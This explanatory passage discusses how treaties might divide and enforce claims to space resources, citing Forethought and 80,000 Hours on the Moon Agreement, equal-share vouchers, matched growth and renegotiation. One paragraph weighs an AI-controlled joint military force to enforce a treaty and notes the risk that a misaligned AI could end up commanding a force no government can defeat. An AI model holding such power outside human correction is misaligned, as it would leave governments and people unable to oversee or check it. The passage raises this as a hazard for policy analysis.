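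A deal between two governments would leave out most of the world. The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to include everyone. It declares the Moon's resources the "common heritage of mankind" and calls for rules to share the benefits fairly once mining becomes feasible, but the largest space powers never joined. 80,000 Hours points out that if everyone had to share everything, nobody would have much reason to collect it. It prefers clear rules for sharing unusually large windfalls but not ordinary profits.

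Smaller countries might get a better deal if the leaders needed them. *How to make the future better* suggests that democracies other than the United States should build up their role in the chip supply chain. That would give them something to withhold while a space industry still imported its chips.

Dividing the resources equally among people would not guarantee a lasting balance either. Forethought cites Russia, which gave its citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people sold them almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. To prevent the same outcome with claims to stars or sunlight, a government could let people trade away only a limited part of their future share, perhaps 10%.

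Enforcing a deal between great powers is harder than designing one, because the side that pulls ahead will be tempted to break it. Forethought first suggests that both sides grow at the same pace and respond to small violations before they become large. This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single violation can be decisive, and both care enough about the future to keep cooperating. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked on a similar principle. It limited defences against nuclear missiles so that the United States and the Soviet Union both remained vulnerable and neither could safely attack.

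In space, the second condition would be the hardest to meet. One hidden self-sufficient factory could be decisive if it had a few years to grow.

The countries could also make a shorter deal and renegotiate later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which made it easier to sign when nobody knew what Antarctica was worth. But an industry that doubles every year would grow about a million-fold in just 20 years. The stronger side could then demand new terms, and both sides might spend the last years of the deal racing to be the stronger one.

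Under Forethought's more ambitious ideas, AI would enforce the treaty. Each country could install systems that automatically punished any violation, including its own, or the two could build a joint military force controlled by AI. Such a force could respond faster than any human institution and might be harder to bribe. But it would need enough power to defeat either government, and its makers would have to know that it would still obey the treaty decades later. If they were wrong, a misaligned AI would control a military force that neither government could defeat.

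80,000 Hours raises a different doubt about all three proposals, which is that later events could undo anything countries agree now. Advanced AI might change governments so much that nobody feels bound by their old promises. For licences and interstellar launches, that is a reason to start with modest rules and improve them. Advance sharing doesn't leave much time for improvement, because countries have to agree while each still thinks it might lose.
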